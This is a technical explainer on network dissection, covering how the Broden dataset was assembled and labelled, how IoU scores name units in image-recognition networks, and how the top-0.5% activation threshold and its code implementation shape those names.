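# The Broden Dataset and IoU Scoring in Network Dissection

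## What network dissection does

Network dissection is a method for naming the individual parts of an image-recognition network. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which pass the pixels of a photograph through a stack of layers to produce a guess such as "kitchen" or "ski resort". People choose the possible guesses in advance, so the outputs already have names. The layers in between contain hundreds or thousands of units, quantities that have no names because training adjusts them only to make the final guess correct. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues proposed naming units automatically by comparing the places in a photograph where each unit's value is high with regions that people had already outlined and labelled, then scoring the match. In a typical result, unit 1573 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, a network 152 layers deep, matches "dog"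 with a score of 0.216.

### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the input value underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into an output grid. One small example in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) is a 3×3 kernel that moves one step at a time over a 4×4 input. The kernel fits in two positions across and two down, so the output is a 2×2 grid.

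The kernel's weights determine which patterns produce a high sum. For example, a 3×3 kernel with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives a sum of 0 over a patch of even grey, because the products cancel. The sum is 3 over a patch that is black (0) in its left two columns and white (1) in its right column. This kernel's output grid therefore has high values wherever the picture gets lighter from left to right.

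A convolutional layer applies many kernels to the same input, and each kernel produces its own output channel, called a unit. The grid of numbers that a unit produces for one image is its activation map. AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, has 256 units in its fifth layer (conv5), each with a 13×13 map. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's maps as input, so a unit deep in the network can respond to something more complicated than an edge.

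The receptive field of a number in an activation map is the region of the original image that can affect it. Two 3×3 convolutions in a row, each moving one step at a time, give a receptive field of 5×5 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate that the receptive field is 195 pixels on a side at the end of AlexNet's convolutional part and 1,507 for ResNet-152, which is wider than the input image.

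These figures overstate the region that matters in practice. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the unit by more paths through the network than pixels at its rim do, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the effective field has a bell-shaped profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the effective field by moving an 11×11 patch across an image in steps of three pixels, which made about 5,000 altered copies, and recording how much each copy changed the unit's activation. At pool5, the layer that condenses the conv5 maps, the measured field averaged about 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical width of 195. A high value in an activation map therefore reflects a neighbourhood of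 the image, and a method that draws that neighbourhood pixel by pixel has to choose where its edges lie.

### Labelled pixels and measures of overlap

Many image collections attach one word to a whole picture, but a segmentation dataset labels the pixels. In ADE20K, one of the collections that Bau and colleagues drew on, a single expert annotator gave every pixel a semantic label, according to *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016). In a photograph of a bedroom, the pixels labelled "bed" make up the label mask for that concept. A segmentation model produces such masks from photographs automatically, and is usually graded by how much its masks overlap the human ones.

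Suppose the photograph contains 300 pixels of dog, and the program marks 100 pixels as dog, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are correct, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Recall is the share of dog pixels that the program marked, 60 out of 300, or 0.20. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that are both dog and marked as dog by the number that are either, which gives 60 out of 340, or about 0.18.

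Precision and recall are each easy to maximize alone. If a dog covers 300 pixels of a 50,000-pixel picture, a program that marks one pixel on the dog's nose has perfect precision but an IoU of 1/300, or about 0.003. A program that marks the entire picture has perfect recall but an IoU of 300/50,000, or 0.006.

A quantile is a cut point in a sorted list. Among 1,000 numbers, the top 1% quantile is the value that only ten of them exceed. Network dissection uses quantiles because activations have no common scale, so an activation of 5 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another. Setting each unit's threshold at the same quantile of its own activations makes the units comparable.

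### Naming units by hand

Before network dissection, researchers mostly looked at pictures to find out what a unit responds to. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped them to the region where the unit was active, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The worker wrote a word or phrase for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Each set also included three decoy images on which the unit scored very low, and the worker had to reject them before submitting the task.

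In pool5 of the network trained on places, 15 units responded to buildings and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. This was surprising because the training images were labeled only with the name of the scene.

Zhou and colleagues also measured each unit's precision, the percentage of the 60 images that fitted the worker's theme. Around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. But each worker judged the images against their own phrase and saw only images that the unit had already ranked at the top. A unit that responded strongly to a few lamps and missed all the others would therefore get 100% precision. Workers also chose different words for the same concept, such as "lamp" and "light", so concepts couldn't be counted consistently across networks. To check their units against pixel labels, the researchers first had to match the workers' phrases by hand to the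 category names of SUN, a collection with 8,220 fully annotated scene photographs. They then measured overlap for the objects in pool5, and one of the measures they used was the Jaccard index, which is another name for IoU.

Labour was the other difficulty. AlexNet, a fairly small network, has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers, so at 60 images per unit a single rater would have to look through 82,560 images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal account of the method, describes using three independent raters per unit for the earlier descriptions. Each rater wrote a short phrase and a confidence score, and where the three disagreed, the phrase with the highest score was used. The paper also gives scale as a reason for automating the work, citing ResNet as too large for human evaluation. The last convolutional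 layer of ResNet-152 alone has more than 2,000 units.

In the 2014 study, a person named the unit before its overlap with labelled pixels was computed. In network dissection, Bau, Zhou and colleagues compute the unit's overlap with every label they have and name the unit after the label with the highest score.

### One unit, step by step

Network dissection treats a unit as a segmentation model, although it wasn't trained to be one. The unit's activation map shows where in the image it is active. Applying a threshold to the map produces a mask, which can be scored like any other segmentation mask. For one unit in conv5 of AlexNet, the procedure is as follows.

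1. Run every image of Broden, the labelled image set that Bau and colleagues merged from existing datasets, through the network, and store the unit's 13×13 activation map for each image. The weights of the network stay as they are.
2. Pool the stored numbers from all the images and find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. This is the unit's activation threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks, filling in the values between the original grid points by interpolation.
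4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the activation threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's activation mask for that image.
5. Compare the activation masks with the label masks of each of Broden's 1,197 concepts in turn, and compute one IoU per concept over the whole image set.
6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. If that score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

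No step involves training. The method uses labels only at step 5, after the mask is fixed, so it compares the same marked pixels with "dog", "wood" and "striped". This keeps the comparison between concepts simple, because the method cannot raise a unit's score for "dog" by choosing a cut-off that suits dogs.

Even detectors can have scores that look low. Bau and colleagues show the two best units they found for each of several objects in networks trained to recognise places. For "train", the best unit in ResNet-152 scored 0.293, and the two best in VGG-16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers, scored 0.126 and 0.058. All three count as detectors. A unit's label is only the closest available concept, and may not describe everything the unit responds to. In GoogLeNet, a unit labelled "airplane", with a score of 0.144, responded to white ellipsoids in general, including jets.

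A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector, because IoU measures how well the unit outlines an object, which is much harder than telling whether the object is present. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on a VGG-16 trained on 365 scene categories, using a top 1% threshold and a segmentation model in place of hand-drawn labels. The training categories included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet unit 150 of the last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. The researchers then used this unit alone to classify ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, and called an image an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation passed 23.4. This rule separated airliners and warplanes from all other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of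 the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing gives 50%).

### What the authors meant by interpretability

In the journal paper, Zhou and colleagues define the interpretability of a network's internal representation as the degree to which it aligns with concepts that people can interpret. They measure this alignment one unit at a time, then summarize a layer by counting its unique detectors, which are the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. Ten units that all match "dog" add one to the count.

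"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" measures how disentangled a representation is, meaning how far its separate variables correspond to separate, meaningful factors in the pictures. Bau et al. expected that networks would also spread some concepts over several units, and knew that their score would miss these.

The interpretability that network dissection measures is separate from how well the network performs its own task. For example, suppose a layer has two units, A for dogs and B for cars, and they are replaced with the mixtures (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. Each new unit responds to a mixture of dogs and cars, so neither can be labeled with a single concept. No information is lost, because the next layer can recover A by subtracting the second mixture from the first and dividing by √2. Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a random rotation to mix all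 256 units of conv5 in this way in an AlexNet trained on places, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues then checked whether the rotation reduced accuracy. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotation experiment also counts against an earlier finding by other researchers that random mixtures of units are as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If that held generally, the number of unique detectors should have stayed about the same after the rotation.

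Ordinary training choices can also move accuracy and the number of detectors in opposite directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but markedly reduced the number of detectors.

IoU scores are used to name units, but finding out whether the network relies on a named unit takes another kind of test. In the 2020 work, Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero and measured how much accuracy fell. Of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were ones that dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%.

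A unit can also score poorly because Broden has no label for the concept it detects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a missing concept. A unit that responded only to the corners of rooms would go through all six steps without getting a fitting name.

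## How the Broden dataset was built

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, combines five existing datasets with colour labels generated by a program. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted it to label concepts at every level, from the colours that dominate a network's early layers to the objects and scenes that appear in later ones. They also released the code that builds it, which gives much of the detail that the short description in their papers leaves out.

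### The five sources

ADE20K supplies scenes, objects and parts. Each photograph has one scene name, such as "street", and a label image in which the colour of each pixel encodes the class number of the object there. To get this number, the program divides the red value by ten, drops the remainder, multiplies by 256 and adds the green value. A pixel with red 20 and green 10 therefore has the number 2 × 256 + 10 = 522, which stands for the 522nd name in ADE20K's list of objects.

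Part labels are in separate files, one for each level of detail. In a photograph of a kitchen, for example, the object file could mark a cupboard, the first part file could mark its door, and the second could mark the door's handle. The program stacks the part files, so a pixel on the handle can have two part labels as well as the object label.

Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part both annotate the photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010, an image-recognition competition. The build script downloads the photographs once, then downloads both sets of annotations. Broden takes object labels from Pascal-Context and part labels from Pascal-Part.

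OpenSurfaces is a collection of photographs with labels for materials, such as metal. Its label files store a material number in the red channel and an object number in the green channel, and the collection also has scene names. Bau and colleagues list it as a source of material labels only. The program that reads OpenSurfaces has a setting that controls which kinds of label it passes on.

Broden's textures come from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), which labels each image with one or more texture words, such as "striped" or "swirly". The program that builds Broden keeps all of an image's words.

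Bau and colleagues give the number of concepts in each category and the average number of images per concept. The table below also shows whether the labels apply to whole images or to pixels, with an example of each.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source | Label applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE20K | whole image | street |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | pixels | flower |
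| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | pixels | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces | pixels | metal |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | DTD | whole image | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | generated by program | pixels | pink |

The number of images per concept varies widely by category, with the average colour appearing in about 1,560 times as many images as the average scene. Scenes make up more than a third of the concepts but have the fewest images each, so one badly chosen photograph matters much more for a scene such as "street" than for a colour such as "pink".

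The averages also imply that Broden contains at least 59,250 images, because each colour appears in 59,250 images on average and no colour can appear in more images than the dataset contains.

### How the colours were generated

A program labelled the colours in Broden using a table from *Learning Color Names for Real-World Applications* (2009). Van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues made the table from Google Images pictures. It gives estimates of how likely people are to use each of eleven colour names for a given mixture of red, green and blue: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow.

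The table has 32 steps for each of red, green and blue, which makes 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 cells. Image files usually store each value as a number from 0 to 255, so the program divides each value by eight and drops the remainder to find the cell. A pixel with red 200, green 30 and blue 30 falls in cell (25, 3, 3). The program then labels the pixel with the most likely color name in that cell. If the probabilities there were 40% red, 35% pink and 25% orange, the pixel would be labeled only "red".

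The lookup labels each pixel using only that pixel's value. A person looking at a white wall with a shadow across it would call the whole wall white, but the pixels in the shadow might have a value of 127 in all three channels, the value that the same program uses to draw "grey". The colour labels therefore describe the light that reached the camera, and a unit that responded to white surfaces regardless of lighting would match "white" less well than a unit that responded to bright pixels.

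The code can also ignore colours that cover only a small share of an image, but the programs that read ADE20K, OpenSurfaces and DTD leave this option off, so a single purple pixel is enough for a photograph to count as containing purple. This probably explains why the average for colours is so high, since a photograph of any complexity is likely to contain a few pixels of nearly every colour.

### Labels for whole images and labels for pixels

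For a whole photograph, a scene label is one number and a texture label is a list of numbers. Objects, materials and colours are labelled with a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and parts can have several such grids. The scoring program accepts all four forms, and treats a label for the whole photograph as a mask covering every pixel.

A scene label covers the whole image, so a unit that responds to only a small part of a scene can't score high on it. Suppose a unit responds only to stoves, and marks 8% of the pixels in every kitchen photograph and none in any other photograph. Its IoU with "kitchen" is 0.08, though its IoU with "stove" could be close to 1. To score well on "kitchen", a unit has to be active over most of the floor, walls and furniture in most of the kitchens.

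A whole-image texture label can also be wrong for some pixels. If a DTD photograph shows a striped shirt in front of a plain wall, the wall counts as "striped" too. A unit that outlined the shirt exactly would get a lower IoU for leaving out the wall.

### Most images have labels in only some categories

The source datasets have different kinds of labels, so an image's categories depend on where it came from. ADE20K photographs can have labels for their scene, objects, parts and colours, but not for materials or textures. Pascal photographs have labels for objects, parts and colours, OpenSurfaces photographs for materials and colours, and DTD images for textures and colours.

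Only a minority of Broden's images have scene or texture labels. The 468 scenes average 38 images each, and each photograph has a single scene, so about 17,800 photographs, at most about 30% of the set, have a scene label that Broden uses. The 47 textures average 140 images each, for a total of 6,580. An image with two textures is counted twice in that total, so at most 11% of Broden's images have a texture label.

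A missing label in Broden doesn't mean that the concept is missing from the picture. An ADE20K photograph of a kitchen with a wooden table has no "wood" label, and a striped shirt in a Pascal photograph has no "striped" label. If the kitchen counted as having no wood, a good wood detector would score lower for finding the table. Bau and colleagues avoid this by scoring each concept only on images that have at least one label in its category.

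Broden tests a unit for "striped" only on photographs that people collected as examples of textures. This protects the score but narrows the test, because the stripes in those photographs may look quite different from stripes on clothes or animals in ordinary scenes.

### Merging the names

The source datasets use different names for the same thing, and often several names for one class. Bau and colleagues wanted every concept to correspond to an English word, so they merged labels that share a synonym. For example, a class called "aeroplane" in one dataset and a class called "airplane, plane" in another should become one concept.

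ADE20K separates the synonyms for a class with commas, and OpenSurfaces uses slashes. The code splits them into a list, then cleans it up as follows.

1. Check whether any name in the list appears in either of two hand-made tables, one of preferred names and one of names to avoid. If none does, leave the list as it is.
2. Put the preferred names at the front. "Aeroplane" becomes "airplane, aeroplane", "shrub" becomes "bush, shrub", and "lift" becomes "elevator, lift".
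3. Remove the names to avoid. If the list contains "car", for example, remove "machine".
4. Remove duplicates.

The table of preferred names started as a list of synonym pairs from ADE20K. Bau and colleagues reviewed the pairs by hand and kept those in which one word could replace the other in its common uses without changing the meaning.

The table of names to avoid keeps unrelated concepts from being merged when they share a synonym. "Can" is slang for a toilet, so a list for toilets might read "toilet, can, throne". The list for tin cans starts as "tin can", and step 2 turns it into "can, tin can". Because both lists contain "can", Broden would merge toilets and tin cans into one concept without step 3. Step 3 prevents this by removing "can" from the toilet list, along with "throne".

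Similarly, "wheel" is an old name for a bicycle. Without the table, the label mask for "wheel" could include whole bicycles, and a unit that precisely picked out bicycle wheels would get a lower score. Other entries keep a computer mouse from being labeled "mouse", a handbag from being labeled "bag" and a lighthouse from being labeled "beacon".

The papers describe this table as a blacklist of 29 overly general synonyms. The code has 30 such pairs, plus some entries for body parts. One pair, meant to stop "head" from being called "caput", has no effect because a later entry for "head" overwrites it, which leaves 29 working pairs.

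Merging gives each concept more images. Bau and colleagues then left out labels with fewer than 10 images. This exclusion matters most for scenes, which average only 38 images per label.

### The "left front cat leg"

Bau and colleagues explain the result with a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". In Broden, this pixel has three labels:

- "cat", a concept that covers cats from all the datasets;
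- "leg", a concept that covers legs from all the datasets;
- "black", from the colour table.

Broden ignores position, so its labels omit the words "left" and "front". For people, the code likewise turns "left arm", "right arm" and "person arm" into "arm".

To see why this helps, suppose that legs of all kinds cover 300,000 pixels of the images, and that the left front legs of cats cover 3,750 of these. A unit that marks exactly the leg pixels has an IoU of 1 with "leg". If Broden had kept the original labels, the same unit would be scored against labels such as "left front cat leg", where its IoU would be 3,750/300,000, or about 0.013. This is below the cutoff of 0.04, so the method would not identify the unit as a leg detector.

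More specialized units can get labels that are too broad. Suppose a unit marks exactly the 15,000 pixels of cat legs. Its IoU with "leg" is 15,000/300,000, or 0.05, and its IoU with "cat" is 15,000/100,000, or 0.15. Network dissection would name it "cat", although it ignores the cat's head, body and tail. If there were a "cat leg" concept, the unit's IoU with it would be 1.

### Why the table has more than 1,197 concepts

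The six rows of the table add up to 1,376 concepts. Zhou and colleagues give the same rows but a total of 1,197, and don't explain the difference of 179. The code suggests that the rows count some concepts twice, because the same label can belong to more than one category.

ADE20K uses a single list of names for objects and parts, so the same label can be used for both. A door, for example, can be an object in a photograph of a hallway and a part in a photograph of a car. Because a label can belong to more than one category, the code assigns each label a "primary" category, the one in which it has the most coverage.

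Scenes and colours can't cause the double counting, because the code adds "-s" to every scene name and "-c" to every colour name. This keeps the scene "street" separate from the object "street". The code removes these endings when it prints the results. The double counting must therefore be among the objects, parts, materials and textures, which have 897 entries in the table. Subtracting the 468 scenes and 11 colours from the 1,197 labels leaves 718 different labels for those entries.

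Most of the overlap has to be between objects and parts. Even if all 32 materials and 47 textures shared names with objects or parts, that would explain only 79 of the 179 extra entries. At least 100 of the 234 parts would therefore also have to be objects. That number is large but plausible, since ADE20K names both from one list.

When a unit matches a label that is both an object and a part, the code reports it only under the label's primary category. If "door" covers more pixels as an object than as a part, a unit that fires only on car doors counts as an object detector. This rule affects comparisons between the numbers of object and part detectors in a layer.

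### Faults in the labels

The code contains some mistakes. For example, ADE20K calls windows "windowpanes", and the table of preferred names should change this to "window". But the entry is misspelt as "windopane", so it never matches. This probably affects only the name, because labels from different datasets still merge if they share the synonym "window". So "windowpane" beside a unit probably doesn't mean anything more specific than "window".

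Unlabelled photographs are potentially a bigger problem. According to a comment in the code, some OpenSurfaces photographs have no labels and should be left out. The lines that would do this are disabled, with a note to handle the problem later, when the datasets are joined. If these photographs did end up in Broden, the scores for materials would skip them because they have no material label. But they would still have colour labels and help set each unit's activation threshold.

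The build script also fixes the version of each source, downloading the ADE20K release of 26 July 2016, version 1.0.1 of DTD and "release 0" of OpenSurfaces. Broden would not include later corrections to those datasets unless somebody changed the script and rebuilt the dataset.

### Image sizes

Bau and colleagues released Broden in three sizes, with images 224, 227 and 384 pixels on a side. AlexNet takes 227-pixel images, while VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet take 224-pixel images. The build script runs the joining program once for each size, so all three versions label the same concepts at different resolutions.

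The code's resizing tool for ADE20K shrinks label maps by copying the label of the nearest original pixel. Averaging neighbouring pixels works for photographs, but averaging class 12 and class 14 would give class 13, which may be unrelated to either.

Small objects can still be lost. In a photograph shrunk from 1,344 pixels wide to 224, a door handle 8 pixels wide ends up one or two pixels wide. The label grids can also be coarser than the images. The scoring program calculates the ratio between the two, and a comment in its code describes label grids of 192×192, half the width of the largest images. At that scale, one misplaced line of pixels is a large share of a thin object such as a lamp post, so a unit that correctly detects the post can have a low IoU.

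## Keeping the top 0.5% of activations

Broden supplies the label masks, but network dissection also needs an activation mask for each unit. Making this mask requires a threshold, which Bau and colleagues set to keep the top 0.5% of the unit's activations. A different percentage would match some units to different concepts.

### The activation threshold

Let a_k be the activation of unit k at one location of its activation map. The activation threshold T_k is the value for which

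P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,

counting every map location in every probe image. T_k is the value 0.5% of the way down a list of all the numbers that the unit produces for Broden, sorted from highest to lowest.

Broden contains 63,305 images, and a unit in conv5 of AlexNet has 13 × 13 = 169 map locations per image. The unit's list of activations therefore has about 10.7 million entries, of which about 53,500 exceed the threshold. These counts differ for the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-152, which have maps of other sizes.

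| Layer | Map size | Locations in Broden | Locations kept | Kept per image, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, last convolutional layer | 7×7 | 3,101,945 | 15,510 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 13×13 | 10,698,545 | 53,493 | 0.85 |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 14×14 | 12,407,780 | 62,039 | 0.98 |

The kept locations cover the same share of the image area in all three layers, because each location in a 7×7 map covers a larger patch of the photograph. Each layer keeps less than one location per image on average, but active locations tend to cluster together. If a conv5 unit has ten active locations in every image where it has any, its activation mask is empty in about 92% of Broden's images.

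### Why each unit has its own threshold

Activation sizes aren't comparable across units, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on them by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged. If network dissection used one fixed threshold for all units, such as 5, this rescaling would enlarge the unit's activation mask and could change its label. With a quantile threshold, T_k also becomes ten times larger, so the mask doesn't change.

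Trained units differ in scale. For the airplane unit in VGG-16, a peak activation of 23.4 separated airplanes from other objects. For a window unit that Bau and colleagues found in a network that generates pictures of kitchens, a peak activation of 8.03 separated pictures with large windows from the others.

A quantile removes these differences in scale, but it also removes differences in how often units are active, which might matter. For example, network dissection would keep 0.5% of locations for a unit that responds strongly to a few hundred photographs and hardly at all to the rest, and the same share for a unit that responds moderately to half of Broden.

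### A fixed budget of pixels

Every unit's activation mask covers about 0.5% of the total area of the 63,305 images, or roughly the area of 317 full images, no matter how common the unit's concept is.

The budget is too large for a rare concept. An average scene has 38 images, so a unit that responded most strongly to every pixel in them would use only 38 images' worth of its budget. The method would fill the other 279 with the unit's next-highest activations, even if they were far weaker and had nothing to do with the scene. An average texture, with 140 images, uses less than half of the budget.

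The top 0.5% of activations cannot cover all of a common concept. If a colour covers a tenth of all pixels, the equivalent of about 6,330 images, a unit that responded to it everywhere could still mark only a twentieth of it, so its IoU could not exceed 0.05.

The top 0.5% of activations are chosen across all of Broden, but each concept's score uses only images with labels in its category. At most about 6,580 images have texture labels. If a unit's highest activations all fell on those images, its mask would cover about 4.8% of their pixels, nearly ten times the nominal 0.5%. If a unit was most active on street photographs, its mask might cover almost nothing in the texture images, and the unit would have almost no chance of matching a texture.

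### How the percentage can decide the name

Changing the percentage of activations kept can change the name given to a unit, even for the same images. Suppose lamps cover 0.2% of the counted pixels and ceilings cover 2%. A unit has its highest activations on lamps, its next-highest on ceilings and lower ones everywhere else. Raising the percentage lowers the threshold, so the mask first fills the lamps, then spreads over the ceilings.

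| Share of pixels kept | IoU with "lamp" | IoU with "ceiling" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.00 | lamp |
| 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.14 | lamp |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.36 | ceiling |
| 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.91 | ceiling |

At 0.5%, for example, the mask contains all of the lamp pixels, which make up 0.2% of all pixels, and ceiling pixels that make up the other 0.3%. Its IoU is 0.2/0.5 = 0.40 with "lamp" and 0.3/(2 + 0.5 − 0.3), or about 0.14, with "ceiling". The unit's label changes from "lamp" to "ceiling" when the mask keeps about 0.77% of pixels. The unit responds to both lamps and ceilings, but network dissection reports only one of them.

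### Units that are zero almost everywhere

AlexNet, VGG and ResNet use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, so many of their activations are exactly zero. If a unit is zero at more than 99.5% of its locations, no value of T_k satisfies the definition, because fewer than 0.5% of the unit's activations are above zero and all of them are above any negative number. In that case, taking the value 0.5% of the way down the sorted list gives T_k = 0.

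The published formula fails when T_k is zero. Bau and colleagues define the activation mask as the pixels where the enlarged map is greater than or equal to T_k, so the mask would then include every pixel of every image. The unit's IoU with a concept would equal the share of the counted pixels that the concept covers. If sky covered 12% of them, a unit that was almost never active would score 0.12 for "sky", three times the cutoff for a detector.

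Bau and colleagues avoid this in their released code by marking only pixels strictly above the threshold. For most units, this gives practically the same mask as the paper's formula, since very few activations exactly equal T_k. For a sparse unit, the strict rule marks the places where the unit is active. A unit that is never active gets an empty mask and a score of zero for every concept. Anyone implementing the paper's formula would need to make the same change.

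Sparse units don't match the budget exactly, even under the strict rule. Suppose a conv5 unit is positive at 0.2% of its locations (about 21,400), each surrounded by zeros. Interpolation turns each isolated value into a bump that slopes down to zero at the neighbouring locations, so the positive area around it is nearly four map squares. The mask would cover up to 0.8% of the pixels, more than the 0.5% budget.

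### How the released code finds the threshold

The code computes T_k from the activation maps at their original size, before it enlarges them. For the 256 units of conv5, that means finding quantiles in about 2.7 billion numbers. Sorting them all would be slow, so the code estimates the quantiles in one pass over the data.

1. Collect a unit's activations in a buffer until it is full.
2. Sort the buffer and keep every other value, starting at random with the first or the second.
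3. Move the surviving values to another buffer, where each one counts double.
4. Repeat with the next activations. When a later buffer fills up, thin it in the same way, so that its survivors count for four, then eight, and so on.
5. At the end, sort the remaining values and use their weights to estimate 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles.

A comment in the code gives the accuracy as better than 0.1%, with about 50,000 stored samples. If this means 0.1% of the whole list, the share of activations above the threshold could be from 0.4% to 0.6%, or 42,800 to 64,200 locations for a conv5 unit. The code uses the same random seed on every run, so repeating the analysis on the same activations gives the same estimate.

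The share also changes when the code enlarges the maps. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, describes T_k as selecting 0.5% "of the pixels". In the code it selects 0.5% of the map locations, and the share of pixels depends on the shape of the unit's activations. For a single location surrounded by zeros, the pixels above the threshold cover about 0.6 of a map square if the activation is twice the threshold, and about 2.7 map squares if it is ten times the threshold. Units with tall, isolated peaks therefore get larger masks than units whose activations barely pass the threshold.

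The code also contains two different percentages. The function that builds the masks defaults to 0.01, and the comment at the top of its file describes a ".01 top cutoff", but the script that runs the whole analysis sets the value to 0.005, as in the paper. Calling the function directly without setting the value would keep 1% of the locations, about 107,000 for a conv5 unit, and could produce different names for the same units. The final results file doesn't show which value the code used, but the name of the intermediate file that stores the overlap counts contains "tally-005" for 0.5% or "tally-01" for 1%.

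The script has no command-line option for changing this value, so a user who wants to test another quantile has to edit the script. The "threshold" option sets the IoU cutoff of 0.04, not the quantile.

### Other ways of choosing a threshold

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a top 1% threshold and defined the quantile over positions in the enlarged activation maps, so it refers directly to pixels. They kept the IoU cutoff of 0.04 and gave no reason in the main text for raising the share from 0.5% to 1%.

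The higher percentage raises the maximum possible score for common concepts and lowers it for rare ones. Its effect on the 2020 results is hard to isolate because the labels and images also changed. The study computed scores on 36,500 held-out scene photographs, so 1% is equivalent to 365 whole images, close to the 317 in the original method.

Bau and colleagues also used the threshold to change a network's output. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of network that produces images, that had learned to draw churches. To add a door to a picture, they chose the 20 units that best matched doors and raised their activations at a chosen place to their thresholds, the top 1% level. Doors appeared readily in buildings, particularly on top of existing windows, but almost never in trees or the sky. Activations at the top 1% level were therefore high enough to have a visible effect,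 but the experiment doesn't show whether lower activations would too.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) used a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, chosen to make the unit's mask as informative as possible about the concept. The measure was the information quality ratio, I/H, where I is the mutual information between the unit's mask and the concept's mask, and H is their joint entropy.

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of whether a pixel is in the activation mask and whether it is in the label mask, taken together. I is the part of this uncertainty that the two masks share, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. The ratio I/H is 1 if each mask completely determines the other and 0 if they are independent.

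For example, suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels. With a high threshold, a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels, all of them on trees. The joint entropy is about 0.498 bits and the mutual information about 0.017 bits, so the ratio is about 0.03. With a lower threshold, the same unit marks 10% of the pixels, 80% of them on trees. The joint entropy is 0.680 bits and the mutual information 0.258 bits, so the ratio is 0.38. Maximizing this ratio would select the lower threshold, although the mask is less precise. The IoU would also rise, from 0.05 to 0.67.

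Choosing a threshold for each concept means a unit no longer keeps a fixed share of its activations, so it can mark a large area for "sky" and a small one for "lamp". The original method compares every concept with the same mask. When the threshold varies by concept, a unit could get a high score partly because the threshold fits chance patterns in the images. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing thresholds on a separate validation set. Scores from the two methods still aren't directly comparable, because a unit has more ways to match a concept when its threshold can change. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues went back to one quantile per unit for GANs as well.

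### What the lower activations do

Network dissection discards a unit's activations below its threshold, but later layers still use them. In ResNet-152, the step after the last convolutional layer averages each unit's map into a single number. Suppose a unit has a value of 10 at 0.5% of its locations, 1 at another 20% and 0 elsewhere. The strong activations contribute 0.05 to the average and the weak ones 0.20, so 80% of the average comes from locations that the mask leaves out.

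Zhou and colleagues also used these sums to explain individual predictions. They multiplied each unit's summed activation by its weight for the predicted class, ranked the units by the result, and described the top units using their names from dissection. The ranking therefore used the whole activation map, although the names came from only the highest activations.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco argue in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that explanations based on only the highest activations are incomplete. Their method clusters each unit's activations into several ranges and labels each range. The labels can be logical combinations of concepts, such as "sky or blue".

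In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin used K-Means to divide each unit's activations into five ranges. K-Means starts with five centre values and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its activations and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The boundaries depend on the unit, so the highest range doesn't contain a fixed percentage of activations, such as the top 0.5%.

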